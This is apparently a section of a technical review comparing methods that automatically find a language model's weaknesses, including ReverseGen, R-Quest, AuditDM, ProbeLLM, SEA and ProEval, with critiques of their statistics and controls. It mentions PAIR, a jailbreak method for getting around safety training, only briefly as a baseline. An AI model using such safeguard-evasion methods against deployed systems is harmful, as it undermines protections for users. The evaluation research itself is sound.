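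Zeng and colleagues report the trained model's accuracy on the whole test but not on each of the nine weaknesses. All nine may have improved a little, or two or three may have improved a lot while the others stayed the same. The second result would suggest that some weaknesses needed a different fix. Zeng and colleagues could already place the test questions on the tree, so measuring each weakness before and after training would have taken almost no extra work. However, 1,000 questions might include too few for some of the weaknesses.

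Before training, a developer can also learn something about why the model fails. EvalTree's results on MATH come from one greedy answer per question. Sampling ten or twenty answers to each question in the weak nodes would take little compute and show which questions the model sometimes solves. If the pass rate on a question is well above zero, the model has at least some of the required ability, and training on similar problems is a reasonable fix. If the pass rate stays at zero, the developer should check for missing knowledge or a wrong reference answer before generating more problems of the same kind.

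## ReverseGen: training a second model to write questions the first one fails

EvalTree and LoopTool can find only weaknesses that show up on a given set of questions. A developer can go beyond that set by training a second model to write new questions that the first model gets wrong. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, ReverseGen, in *Forewarned is Forearmed*. A "proposer" model writes questions to test a "target" model. Training the proposer on the target's failures made the target's confidence a better guide to its accuracy, but had no measurable effect on its performance in mathematics.

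### One round of ReverseGen

The proposer starts as an ordinary language model. Li, Gao and colleagues fine-tune it on a seed set of questions, using prompts that list three questions and have the proposer write a fourth. It then writes thousands of new questions. Software removes near-duplicates, and gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, discards invalid questions and writes reference answers to the rest. The target answers each remaining question once, using greedy decoding.

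Here is an invented example with four questions:

| Proposer's question | Reference | Target's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A £40 shirt is 25% off. What does it cost? | £30 | £30 | Rejected |
| A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the journey? | 95 minutes | 95 minutes | Rejected |
| A price rises by 20%, then falls by 20% to £48. What was it at first? | £50 | £48 | Preferred |
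| One tap fills a tank in 6 hours. How long do two taps take? | – | – | Discarded as invalid |

The target failed the price question, so that question forms one pair with the shirt question and another with the train question. The proposer learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

L = −log σ( β log [P(x⁺|z) / P₀(x⁺|z)] − β log [P(x⁻|z) / P₀(x⁻|z)] )

Here x⁺ is the question the target failed, x⁻ is the one it answered correctly, and z is the prompt. P is the proposer's current probability of writing a question, P₀ is that probability at the start of the round, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how far the proposer can move from its starting point. At first both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the proposer becomes twice as likely to write the price question and half as likely to write the shirt question, the loss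 falls to 0.626.

The proposer learns only which questions the target failed. Unlike LoopTool's generator, it doesn't receive the target's answers or any explanation of the mistakes. If the proposer generalizes well, it will write more questions about successive percentage changes in the next round. After the last round, it writes a final set of questions, gpt-4o-mini answers them, and the target trains on the questions and answers. The published procedure doesn't test the target on this final set before training, so the set can include many questions the target already gets right.

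### The honesty experiment

Li, Gao and colleagues wanted a model that is confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. The target was Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, and the proposer was Llama 2 7B, warmed up on 2,448 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The target answered each question ten times. A question counted as a failure if the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they were, was above the median for the MMLU questions, whether or not the answers were correct.

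The target model was then trained with R-Tuning, an existing method that adds "I am unsure" to the answers for uncertain questions. The main measure was average precision, which is high when the model's most confident answers are the correct ones. Random confidence would give a score roughly equal to the model's accuracy.

| Training data | Examples | Average precision | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
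| Human-written MMLU questions | 2,448 | 0.701 | 48.15 |
| Proposer without failure feedback | 2,448 | 0.685 | 44.46 |
| ReverseGen | 2,448 | 0.703 | 44.91 |
| Proposer without failure feedback | 10,000 | 0.729 | 46.80 |
| ReverseGen | 10,000 | 0.763 | 48.03 |

The paper's reported gain of 8.84% is the relative increase from 0.701 to 0.763, and it compares 10,000 synthetic questions with 2,448 human ones. With equal amounts of data, ReverseGen's average precision was practically the same and its accuracy was three points lower. Comparing results with and without failure feedback shows the effect of feedback more clearly. It added 0.018 with 2,448 examples and 0.034 with 10,000. The latter is a little over half of the reported gain, and the rest came from having many more questions.

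One round of preference learning raised the share of the proposer's questions that the target model answered with uncertainty from 14.3% to 23.8%. The paper has no repeated runs, so it's hard to know how stable this increase is.

### The mathematics experiment

For mathematics, the target was Llama 3 8B Instruct and the proposer was Llama 3 8B. The seed set had 10,000 questions that the target had already failed, drawn from two public collections. A greedy answer counted as a failure if it didn't match gpt-4o-mini's. Every method supplied 7,903 training examples. The tests were GSM8K and GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K questions so that models are more likely to get them wrong.

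| Training data | GSM8K (%) | GSM-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.89 | 58.78 |
| WizardMath (prompts for questions of varying difficulty) | 80.05 | 58.75 |
| LLM2LLM (prompts for variations on failed questions) | 80.14 | 57.67 |
| Proposer without failure feedback | 81.44 | 59.00 |
| ReverseGen | 80.93 | 59.31 |

Failure feedback lowered the GSM8K score by half a point, or about seven of its 1,319 questions, and raised the GSM-Plus score by a third of a point. Both differences are within sampling error, so the experiment found no measurable benefit from adding preference learning. This isn't evidence that training on failures is useless, because the proposer without feedback had also learned from questions that the target failed.

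In another test, Li, Gao and colleagues gave harder questions more reference solutions, and ReverseGen reached 82.26% and 59.92%. They did not test the proposer without failure feedback in this setting, so the improvement may have come from the extra solutions.

Li, Gao and colleagues also prompted a stronger mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to write questions, using ones the target had failed as examples. Training the target on these questions lowered its GSM-Plus score by nearly four points, to 55.00%. They conclude that prompting is not enough without preference learning. But training on questions from their own proposer gave a score of 59.00% without preference learning, so the warm-up, or some other difference between the two question-writers, more likely explains the drop.

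In a separate safety experiment, training on the proposer's questions made the target less likely to give harmful answers.

### Why rewarding failure produces bad questions

The proposer gets the same reward whether the target fails because it lacks a skill or because the question has no correct answer. In the invented example, gpt-4o-mini detected that the question about the taps didn't give the second tap's speed. If it had instead assumed that both taps ran at the same speed and written "3 hours" as the reference answer, a target that pointed out the missing information would have been marked wrong, and the proposer would have been trained to leave information out.

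Even a good filter leaves the proposer some incentive to write invalid questions. Suppose the proposer writes 1,000 questions, of which 100 are invalid, and the filter misses 20 of those. The target fails all 20, along with 180 of the 900 valid questions. Invalid questions then make up 10% of the preferred set and none of the rejected set, so every pair that includes one trains the proposer to write more like it. ReverseGen drops the invalid questions it catches, so the proposer never learns to avoid them. The problem grows as the target improves. If the target failed only 45 of the valid questions, invalid ones would make up 31% of the preferred set.

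Li, Gao and colleagues do not report how many bad questions get past gpt-4o-mini. One of the three examples they print from the honesty experiment defines two cubic polynomials, f and g, and asks for f(g(x)). All four of the original options are cubics, but the correct answer has degree nine. The researchers had added "None" as a fifth option, which the target chose once in ten attempts. A faulty question like this does little harm in honesty training, where "I am unsure" is a sensible response, but in mathematics training the target would learn a wrong answer from it.

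The filter for repetition is also weak. It treats two questions as duplicates only if their words overlap by about 90% or more. For example, one of the paper's mathematics questions gives the size of a class and the numbers of students who took physics, chemistry or neither, and asks how many took both. The question has 19 different words and numbers. Changing all four numbers leaves 15 shared out of 23 across both versions, an overlap of 65%, so the filter would keep both. For the safety experiment, Li, Gao and colleagues describe a stricter filter that compares meanings.

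### What happens over many rounds

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both faults in R-Zero, a system that repeatedly trains a proposer and a solver against each other. R-Zero rewards the proposer most when half of the solver's sampled answers agree, so the reward is for causing uncertainty rather than outright failure. Either rule can reward a confusing question. R-Zero has no validity filter, and the model GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of its questions valid in round one but only 39.5% in round five. R-Zero then keeps only questions with middling agreement, which reduced the valid share to 27.6%.

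Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether invalid questions do harm by training one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the 507. On average across seven mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model scored 46.2%, the model trained on the original set scored 46.5%, and the model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9%. Training on a set with 40% invalid questions therefore barely improved the model.

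The questions were also very repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from round five. R-Zero penalizes similar wording, but its measure of word overlap had split the largest type into 22 clusters, which weakened the penalty.

Their remedy, R-Quest, trains the solver to recognize invalid questions and gives the proposer a negative reward when more than half of the solver's responses reject a question. A copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others, and the proposer gets no reward if any are of the same type. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 51.9%, while R-Zero had fallen to 34.6%, far below the untrained model.

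In a test of R-Quest's validity check on a held-out set, the solver from round ten rejected 86% of the invalid questions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.9%, which implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. R-Quest uses the solver's most common answer as the reference, and in that round this answer was correct for only 55% of valid questions.

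Other systems reward the proposer only if the target sometimes succeeds. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common version of this rule, in which the reward is 1 minus the pass rate, provided some attempts succeed and some fail. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) treats a very low pass rate as a sign that the question is invalid. ReverseGen can't make this check in mathematics because it collects only one answer. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead has a separate verifier approve each problem and its reference answer before a failure can count.

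Even perfect checking of answers doesn't guarantee useful questions. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a proposer to write theorems for Lean, a program that checks proofs. When the reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, the theorems became long and convoluted, and over 80% ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". Adding a model that scored each theorem for relevance and clarity prevented this.

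### AuditDM: using disagreement instead of a known answer

AuditDM applies a similar idea to multimodal models, which answer questions about images. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, train Gemma 3 4B as an "auditor". For a given image, it can write a question, a caption from which an image generator makes a new picture, or an instruction for editing the original. Its reward is

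s = D(target's answer, reference answer)

where D is 1 if the two answers differ in meaning and 0 if they agree. GRPO then makes the outputs that caused disagreement more probable. To compare two models, Liu, Mao and colleagues use one of them as the reference. To find one model's weaknesses, they use the consensus of several others.

This assumes that a question is answerable if the reference models agree on the answer, and that the target is rarely right when all of them are wrong. Liu, Mao and colleagues checked 1,000 disagreements by hand and found that the target had really failed in 81.3% of them. In another 11.5%, the question was ambiguous and the target's answer was acceptable. In the remaining 7.2%, the image did not contain the answer.

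The trained auditor exposed an error by PaliGemma 2 3B in 91.1% of attempts, compared with 21.4% for an untrained auditor instructed to write difficult questions. Any mismatch with an answer from stronger models counted as an error, so the 91.1% may include ambiguous questions.

When a task already has labelled training data, the auditor writes one new example for each original, and the target trains on both. PaliGemma 2 3B improved on all eight tasks. Its score rose from 76.0% to 85.3% on AI2D, a test of questions about diagrams, and from 54.0% to 63.8% on ChartQA, beating the 28-billion-parameter version on both. But the comparison model trained only on the original examples, so these gains reflect both extra data and targeting.

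Without labels, AuditDM starts from 1.3 million images. Auditors saved at different stages of training produce questions, new images and machine-generated answers, Gemma 3 4B trains on them, and the cycle runs twice. Here there is a control that used the same images but no auditor:

| Benchmark (%) | Gemma 3 4B | Same images, no auditor | AuditDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 67.6 | 69.6 | 75.0 |
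| MMMU | 39.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| RealWorldQA | 54.5 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
| POPE | 85.1 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 58.8 | 59.7 | 64.5 |

The average leaves out an eighth benchmark, MME, which uses a different scale. Extra training on the same images accounts for only 0.9 of the 5.7 points gained. However, Gemma 3 4B wrote the control's questions for images that had none, and the paper does not say which model answered them. AuditDM's answers seem to come from the reference models, some of them stronger than Gemma 3 4B. If the control lacked those answers, much of AuditDM's lead could come from the stronger models' answers rather than from questions aimed at weaknesses. A control with ordinary questions answered by the same reference models would show whether it does.

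Writing questions generally helped more than making images. In tests on PaliGemma 2 3B at a lower resolution, new questions alone raised the AI2D score from 74.7% to 78.2%. Fully regenerated images lowered the score, probably because the image generator draws diagrams badly.

### Compared with probing a given dataset

A trained question-writer can test combinations of skills that a dataset lacks, and it can keep writing new questions after the model has mastered every example in the dataset. AuditDM found that the 28-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 did worse than the 3-billion-parameter version on some generated questions about colour and counting, even though the larger model scored better on average.

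But a question-writing model rewarded for finding failures may keep returning to the first weakness it finds. An earlier system, AutoDetect, prompts language-model agents to plan topics, write questions and analyse the answers, without training any of them. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared it with a search method on instruction-following tasks. The search method found failures in 72.9% of attempts and AutoDetect in 56.8%. But Llama 2 7B scored 42.5% on IFEval after training on AutoDetect's questions and 34.8% after training on the search method's, so the method that found more failures did not produce the better training data.

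This approach can also take a lot of compute. Training the auditor and generating the data for Gemma 3 4B took about 1,470 GPU-hours. LoopTool's probing, judging and generation took 10.4 GPU-hours in the first round, though for a training set about seventy times smaller.

The biggest problem with generating new questions is that the right answers are uncertain. A dataset comes with reference answers, which LoopTool's judge can compare with the model's own. For a new question, the reference usually comes from another model, and in ReverseGen that model also decides whether the question is valid. Suppose its answers are wrong 5% of the time and the target's are wrong 20% of the time, independently and almost never in the same way. About a fifth of the apparent failures would have a wrong reference. If the target's error rate also fell to 5%, the share would be about half. ReverseGen and AuditDM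 therefore suit targets that are clearly weaker than the models supplying the answers. To use them on the strongest models, a developer would need another way to check answers, such as running code or verifying a proof.

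## ProbeLLM: searching for failures that static benchmarks miss

ReverseGen and AuditDM train a model to write difficult questions. ProbeLLM, which Huang and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, instead uses an existing model to write the questions and a search algorithm to choose which earlier question to build on next. For four models, they compared the failures ProbeLLM found with failures on static benchmarks. The benchmark failures formed 2 to 6 groups per model, and ProbeLLM's formed 10 to 19. ProbeLLM's groups were also much smaller, so the extra groups may be new weaknesses or a finer division of the same ones.

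### How the search spends its budget

ProbeLLM looks for a model's failures using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games such as Go. A game program tries moves, records the results, and spends more of its remaining trials on the moves that have worked. In ProbeLLM, a move is a new question based on an earlier one, and it works if the target model answers incorrectly. Each question is a node in a tree, and the questions based on it are its children.

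ProbeLLM first runs the target on a benchmark until it has collected a set number of failures. These become the starting points of two trees, called Macro and Micro. To find new weak areas for the Macro tree, a language model called the generator receives one typical question from each topic the search has covered and is asked to write a question on a different topic. For the Micro tree, the generator changes details of an earlier question, such as a name or a date, to test whether the target also fails on similar questions. The search stops after 100 new questions per benchmark, so every question on a new topic leaves one fewer for examining a known weakness.

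For each node v, the program keeps two counts. N(v) is the number of questions written so far from v or its descendants, and E(v) is how many of those the target failed. At a node u, the search moves to the child with the highest value of

score(v) = E(v) / N(v) + β √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

with 1 in place of N(v) if it is zero. The first term is the failure rate so far. The second is a bonus for children that the search has rarely tried, and the constant β sets its size. ProbeLLM uses the same kind of rule to choose between Macro and Micro.

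Suppose β = 1 and a node with 30 visits already has its maximum of three children, so the search must continue from one of them. The natural logarithm of 30 is 3.40.

| Child | Visits | Failures | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 1.40 |

The search picks C, although C has the lowest failure rate, because three questions are too few to rule it out. The generator then writes a new question from C. If the target fails it, C's score rises to 1.43 and the search picks C again. If the target answers correctly, C's score falls to 1.18 and the search moves to A. With β = 0.5, A would have ranked first from the start, scoring 1.02 to C's 0.87.

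Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on five seed benchmarks, generating 500 new questions per model. The share of Macro questions ranged from 27% to 82% and was not consistently related to the failure rate. They take this as support for letting the search set the balance between Macro and Micro, but it is equally consistent with the balance making little difference. Runs using only Macro or only Micro would help show which explanation is right.

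On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 80% of ProbeLLM's questions led to failures, compared with 50% for AutoDetect and 41% for PAIR, a method designed to get around a model's safety training. ProbeLLM's generator also had better tools than the other two methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the tree search.

### Writing and checking the questions

ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer. The generator, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, can search the web for evidence and run Python code to calculate an answer. If the code fails, the generator gets the error message and up to three more attempts. ProbeLLM discards the question if they all fail. GPT-5.2 also judges whether the target model's answer agrees with the reference answer. Each question costs less than ten cents on average.

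Five people with a computer-science background reviewed a sample of the questions. They rated 93.6% of the questions answerable, 96.4% unambiguous, and 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They agreed with the judge's verdict in every case they checked. These are good results for machine-written questions, but, as with ReverseGen, wrong references make up a larger share of the apparent failures than of all the questions. If 6.4% of the references are wrong and the target's answer never matches a wrong reference, about one in six apparent failures would be false for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed 38% of the questions based on MMLU. For Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 86%, the share would be about one in thirteen.

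Like ReverseGen's training, the search rewards false failures as well as real ones, so it will generate more questions on topics where the generator often gets the answer wrong.

A comparison of question generators suggests that some of the failures ProbeLLM reports come from faulty questions or wrong reference answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 failed 32% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash 31%. When the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, the rates rose to 46% and 56%. Failure rates were higher with Llama for all four targets in this experiment, although Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM works with different generators and that stronger ones expose more failures. Llama probably wrote more faulty questions or wrong references, rather than being better at finding GPT-5.2's weaknesses. People would need to check each generator's questions separately to confirm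 this.

### From single failures to failure modes

ProbeLLM groups related failures into "failure modes." GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each answer, and an embedding model turns the question and this description into a single vector. Including the description is meant to separate different mistakes on the same topic. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, then finds dense groups of vectors and sets aside isolated ones as noise.

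A language model reads a few failures from the centre of each group and a few from its edge, then names the group. Each failure from the edge comes with the most similar question that the target got right. Without these successes, the name could easily be too broad, such as "errors in multiplication" for a model that multiplies small numbers correctly but not large ones.

In one of the paper's examples, a database design task, the target model defined separate tables for books and authors, linked by a third table, but also left an author column in the book table. This stored the same information in two places, so it could become inconsistent. The description of this failure mode is specific enough to guide the writing of training examples. However, the task asked for a design and a justification, so other designs could also have been acceptable.

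Many of the failures ProbeLLM finds don't fit any failure mode. Among the five models with published figures, HDBSCAN labeled between 32% and 51% of these failures as noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 37%, compared with 61% for failures found by AutoDetect and 77% for those found by PAIR.

### Do more clusters mean more weaknesses?

The published comparison gives the number of clusters and their average size. Multiplying the two gives the total number of failures in clusters:

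| Target model | Benchmarks: clusters × average size | Total | ProbeLLM: clusters × average size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 × 30.25 | 121 | 10 × 10.80 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 × 60.25 | 241 | 19 × 12.58 | 239 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 × 114.00 | 228 | 11 × 13.55 | 149 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 × 25.00 | 150 | 18 × 10.61 | 191 |

For Llama, about 240 failures from static benchmarks form 4 clusters, while about the same number from ProbeLLM form 19. ProbeLLM's failures form more clusters because they are more spread out, not because there are more of them.

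Huang and colleagues interpret this as a more varied and detailed set of weaknesses. The format of the questions could also explain much of it. A benchmark's items tend to look alike. In every HellaSwag item, for example, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. Failures on five benchmarks might therefore form about five clusters, however many weaknesses caused them. ProbeLLM's Macro search is designed to vary the topic, which would produce more clusters even if the same weakness caused the failures in several of them.

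A second test clustered equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks together. Only a small fraction of the clusters contained failures from both sources, and many contained only ProbeLLM's. This is better evidence that ProbeLLM finds failures the benchmarks miss, because many clusters would have been mixed if it had only divided the same failures more finely. But the two sources still differ in style, and questions written by GPT-5.2 may form their own clusters because they are longer or cover more specialized subjects.

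A useful control would be to cluster the questions that the target model answered correctly. If these also formed many more clusters for ProbeLLM than for the benchmarks, with little overlap between the two sets, the difference in failures would come mainly from the questions asked. If the gap were much larger for failures than for correct answers, it would more likely reflect the model's weaknesses.

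Human reviewers also checked whether the clusters were coherent. They saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. So the clusters contain related failures. The test is weaker evidence that neighbouring clusters represent different weaknesses, because a failure from a distant cluster is easy to spot by its topic. A test of that should take the odd failure from the nearest cluster.

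The number of clusters also depends on HDBSCAN's settings. Huang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination shared one under 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the model. The core groups are fairly stable, but there is no single correct number of clusters.

Across the 12 models, the correlation between a model's failure rate and its number of failure clusters was 0.86. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. That is plausible, but every model answered 500 questions, so the algorithm had more failures to group for the weaker models, which could also produce more clusters. Clustering the same number of failures from each model would remove this effect.

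ProbeLLM very probably finds some weaknesses that these benchmarks miss, since it covers topics they don't contain. The ratio of 19 clusters to 4 doesn't show that it found almost five times as many weaknesses.

### Training on what the search found

Huang and colleagues also trained two models on the failures ProbeLLM found, mixing in questions the models had answered correctly to preserve their existing skills. They used GRPO with eight sampled answers per question and GPT-5.2 as the judge. The models' performance on a set of questions they had mostly failed rose as the number of training examples increased to between 150 and 200, then declined slightly with more. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same.

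Some of the improvement on the failed questions could have occurred without useful training. A model that answers a question correctly half the time may fail it during the search and still has an even chance of passing the next time. The Micro search also writes close variations of questions, so a test question may closely resemble a training question unless the developer puts each cluster entirely in the training set or the test set. The experiment shows that a developer can train on these failures without obvious damage, but it doesn't show how much the search contributed, because it had no comparison model trained on the same number of untargeted examples.

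### SEA: searching a knowledge base for factual errors

Wrong reference answers are less of a problem if every question comes from a trusted text. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents stochastic error ascent (SEA), which searches a large knowledge base for facts that a language model gets wrong. SEA is designed for closed models, which outsiders can only question through a paid service, so the number of questions is strictly limited.

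SEA starts from errors it has observed and retrieves passages with a similar meaning, assuming the model is likely to have related gaps. If a model gives the wrong date for a minor treaty, for example, SEA might next test it on other treaties from the same period. It searches first for documents and then for paragraphs within them, asks the model about the new material, and repeats the process with any new errors. It also records how errors relate to one another in a directed graph without loops, which a developer can use to trace how one error led to others and to look for systematic gaps.

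Song and colleagues compared SEA with two other systems. Automated Capability Discovery has a language model invent tasks to explore what another model can do, and AutoBencher builds new benchmarks automatically.

| SEA compared with | Errors found | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Capability Discovery | 40.7 times more | 599 times lower |
| AutoBencher | 26.7% more | 9 times lower |

AutoBencher is a more informative comparison for SEA than Automated Capability Discovery, which explores abilities in general and was not meant to collect factual errors. SEA's main advantage over AutoBencher is its lower cost. It found about 127 errors for every 100 that AutoBencher found, at roughly 14% of the total cost (1.267 / 9).

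An error count has the same problem as ProbeLLM's cluster count. SEA looks for new errors near old ones, so a hundred errors might come from a hundred separate gaps or from one poorly covered subject. This may not matter much for training, since a model that knows little about a subject needs many facts about it. But the count doesn't measure how much knowledge the model lacks. SEA also can't find errors about anything missing from the knowledge base.

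### From a failure search to a failure rate

Neither ProbeLLM nor SEA can measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because both select questions that the model is likely to get wrong. A developer who knows how likely the search was to select each question can sometimes recover the overall failure rate by weighting the answers.

The invented benchmark has 900 items on skill A and 100 on skill B, and a model scores 95% on A and 40% on B. A developer who wants to examine B draws 100 items from each. If the sample matches the true rates, the model gets 95 + 40 = 135 of the 200 right, or 67.5%. Each A item had a 1 in 9 chance of selection, so it represents nine items and gets a weight of 9. All the B items are in the sample, so each gets a weight of 1.

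| | Sampled | Correct | Chance of selection | Weight | Weighted correct | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 100 | 95 | 1/9 | 9 | 855 | 900 |
| Skill B | 100 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 135 | | | 895 | 1,000 |

The weighted score is 895 / 1,000 = 89.5%, which equals the model's score on the whole benchmark. Concentrating on B does not reduce precision here. As an estimate for similar questions, the weighted score has a standard error of about 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 for 200 items drawn at random, only about 20 of which would be on B.

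The developer can also weight the skills to match real use. If 30% of users' requests need skill B, the expected accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5%. The benchmark's 89.5% would then be too high.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used it to measure very rare failures on grade-school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a template with changeable names and numbers. The failures were highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of the errors by the open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

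Kim and colleagues' program first learns which values cause failures, then tests those more often. If P is the normal probability of a question and Q is its probability under the search, each failure counts as P/Q. Suppose 2/7 normally appears in 5% of the questions and the search uses it in 50%. A failure with 2/7 then gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1, and a failure with any other value gets 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. The resulting estimate of the normal failure rate is unbiased as long as Q is above zero for every question that can cause a failure. They ensure this by always mixing in some questions from the normal distribution.

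Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around ten million runs with ordinary sampling. In the best case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision, but in one of the weaker cases only 3.7 times fewer, because the failures were less concentrated.

Such rates matter because a rare but severe failure can become a practical problem when a model has many users, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method estimates the probability of a rare answer by sampling only from the original model, while repeatedly shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for the failure. A search for failures can therefore estimate a failure rate if its designers track the probabilities from the start.

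*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes, however, that weighting can use only the failures that a search produces, so a limited search may miss others. The estimate also becomes unstable when a few failures carry most of the weight. In the example with 2/7, one failure elsewhere counts as much as 19 failures with that fraction, so a single chance event can change the result considerably.

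ProbeLLM doesn't meet the basic requirement because its generator writes new questions based on all the earlier results, and nobody knows how likely it was to write a particular question or how often a user would ask it. The practical solution is to run a separate random sample of real requests, or a static benchmark if no real requests are available, and to use ProbeLLM only for diagnosis.

### ProEval: estimating a score and finding failures with one model

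*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team separate from the one behind ProbeLLM, instead uses other models' past results to predict how a new model will do on every question in a benchmark. It then corrects these predictions using a few of the new model's answers. The predictions guide both the estimate of the overall score and the search for failures.

ProEval makes its predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an expected value and an uncertainty for each question. When past models have answered the same questions, the starting prediction for a question is the share of those models that failed it. ProEval also calculates which questions they tended to fail together. If the new model answers question 1, with result y₁ (1 for a failure and 0 for a success), the prediction for question 2 becomes

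new m₂ = m₂ + [c₁₂ / (c₁₁ + σ²)] × (y₁ − m₁)

where m₁ and m₂ are the starting predictions, c₁₂ is the covariance between the questions, c₁₁ is the variance of question 1, and σ² allows for noise. Suppose 30% of past models failed question 1 and 20% failed question 2, with c₁₂ = 0.12, c₁₁ = 0.20 and σ² = 0.04. The fraction in brackets is then 0.5. If the new model fails question 1, the prediction for question 2 rises from 20% to 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 55%. If it succeeds, the prediction falls to 5%.

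The estimated failure rate is the average prediction over the whole benchmark, including questions the new model never answered. To improve this estimate, ProEval picks the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty of the average. To find failures, it considers only questions the model will probably fail and picks the one with the most uncertain prediction. It can also give such questions to a language model as examples for writing new ones. Because the average covers the original benchmark, the search for failures doesn't distort it as it would distort a raw failure rate.

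The table gives the average error, in percentage points, when ProEval estimated the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1% of each benchmark. For GSM8K, 1% is about 13 questions.

| Benchmark | Random questions, plain average | Random questions, ProEval's predictions | Selected questions, ProEval's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MMLU (professional law) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
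| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| DICES | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Mean of all nine benchmarks | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the other models' results, which reduce the mean error by 4.0 points even when questions are chosen at random. Careful selection reduces it by another 1.2 points. The paper's main claim is that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer questions than other methods to come within one point of the true rate. It often did so after one or two answers, which contain very little information about a model, so such an estimate mostly reflects the results of similar models. The main comparison doesn't include the average score of those models, which would have been a useful baseline because it requires no new testing.

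In the search for failures, ProEval chose or wrote 100 questions per run for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3 Pro as the question-writer. These are the shares that the target failed:

| Questions | StrategyQA style (%) | GSM8K style (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing, chosen at random | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| Existing, chosen by ProEval | 48.0 | 30.0 |
| New, written without examples | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| New, from random examples | 22.3 | 6.3 |
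| New, from examples chosen by ProEval | 40.3 | 27.7 |
| New, from chosen examples on an assigned topic | 26.0 | 31.3 |

The rows for random and chosen examples provide the control that ProbeLLM lacks, because the same model wrote the questions and only the choice of examples differed. Choosing the examples instead of picking them at random raised the failure rate from 22.3% to 40.3% in one case and from 6.3% to 27.7% in the other. Assigning a topic, meant to keep the writer model from repeating itself, gave mixed results. On StrategyQA it found fewer failures than writing without examples. But the 30.3% failure rate for writing without examples may be a fluke, since the same method found failures in only 20.5% of attempts on Gemma 3, a weaker model.

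Four of the researchers checked 80 of the generated questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro's reference answer was wrong for eight. On five of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so ProEval counted a real failure as a success. On two it gave a different wrong answer, and on one it gave the right answer with faulty reasoning. Huang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the reported failure rates are too low. Eight questions are little evidence for that conclusion, but they show that wrong reference answers can hide failures as well as create false ones. Models from the same developer may be especially likely to share mistakes, so using another company's model to write the questions would be a better check.

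### What ProEval's estimates assume

ProEval assumes that a new model fails in similar ways to past models. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues used results from a poorly matched model, the error increased by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models by their results on other benchmarks, uses only results from the new model's group, and gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three models. This precaution is sensible, but a model can resemble others on past benchmarks and still differ on the next one.

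The paper also proves that the estimate is unbiased if the new model and the past ones come from the same statistical population, so the proof does not cover an unusual model. The paper's limit on the error is useful only when there are more past models than test questions. The experiments used only 16 models, while GSM8K alone has 1,319 questions.

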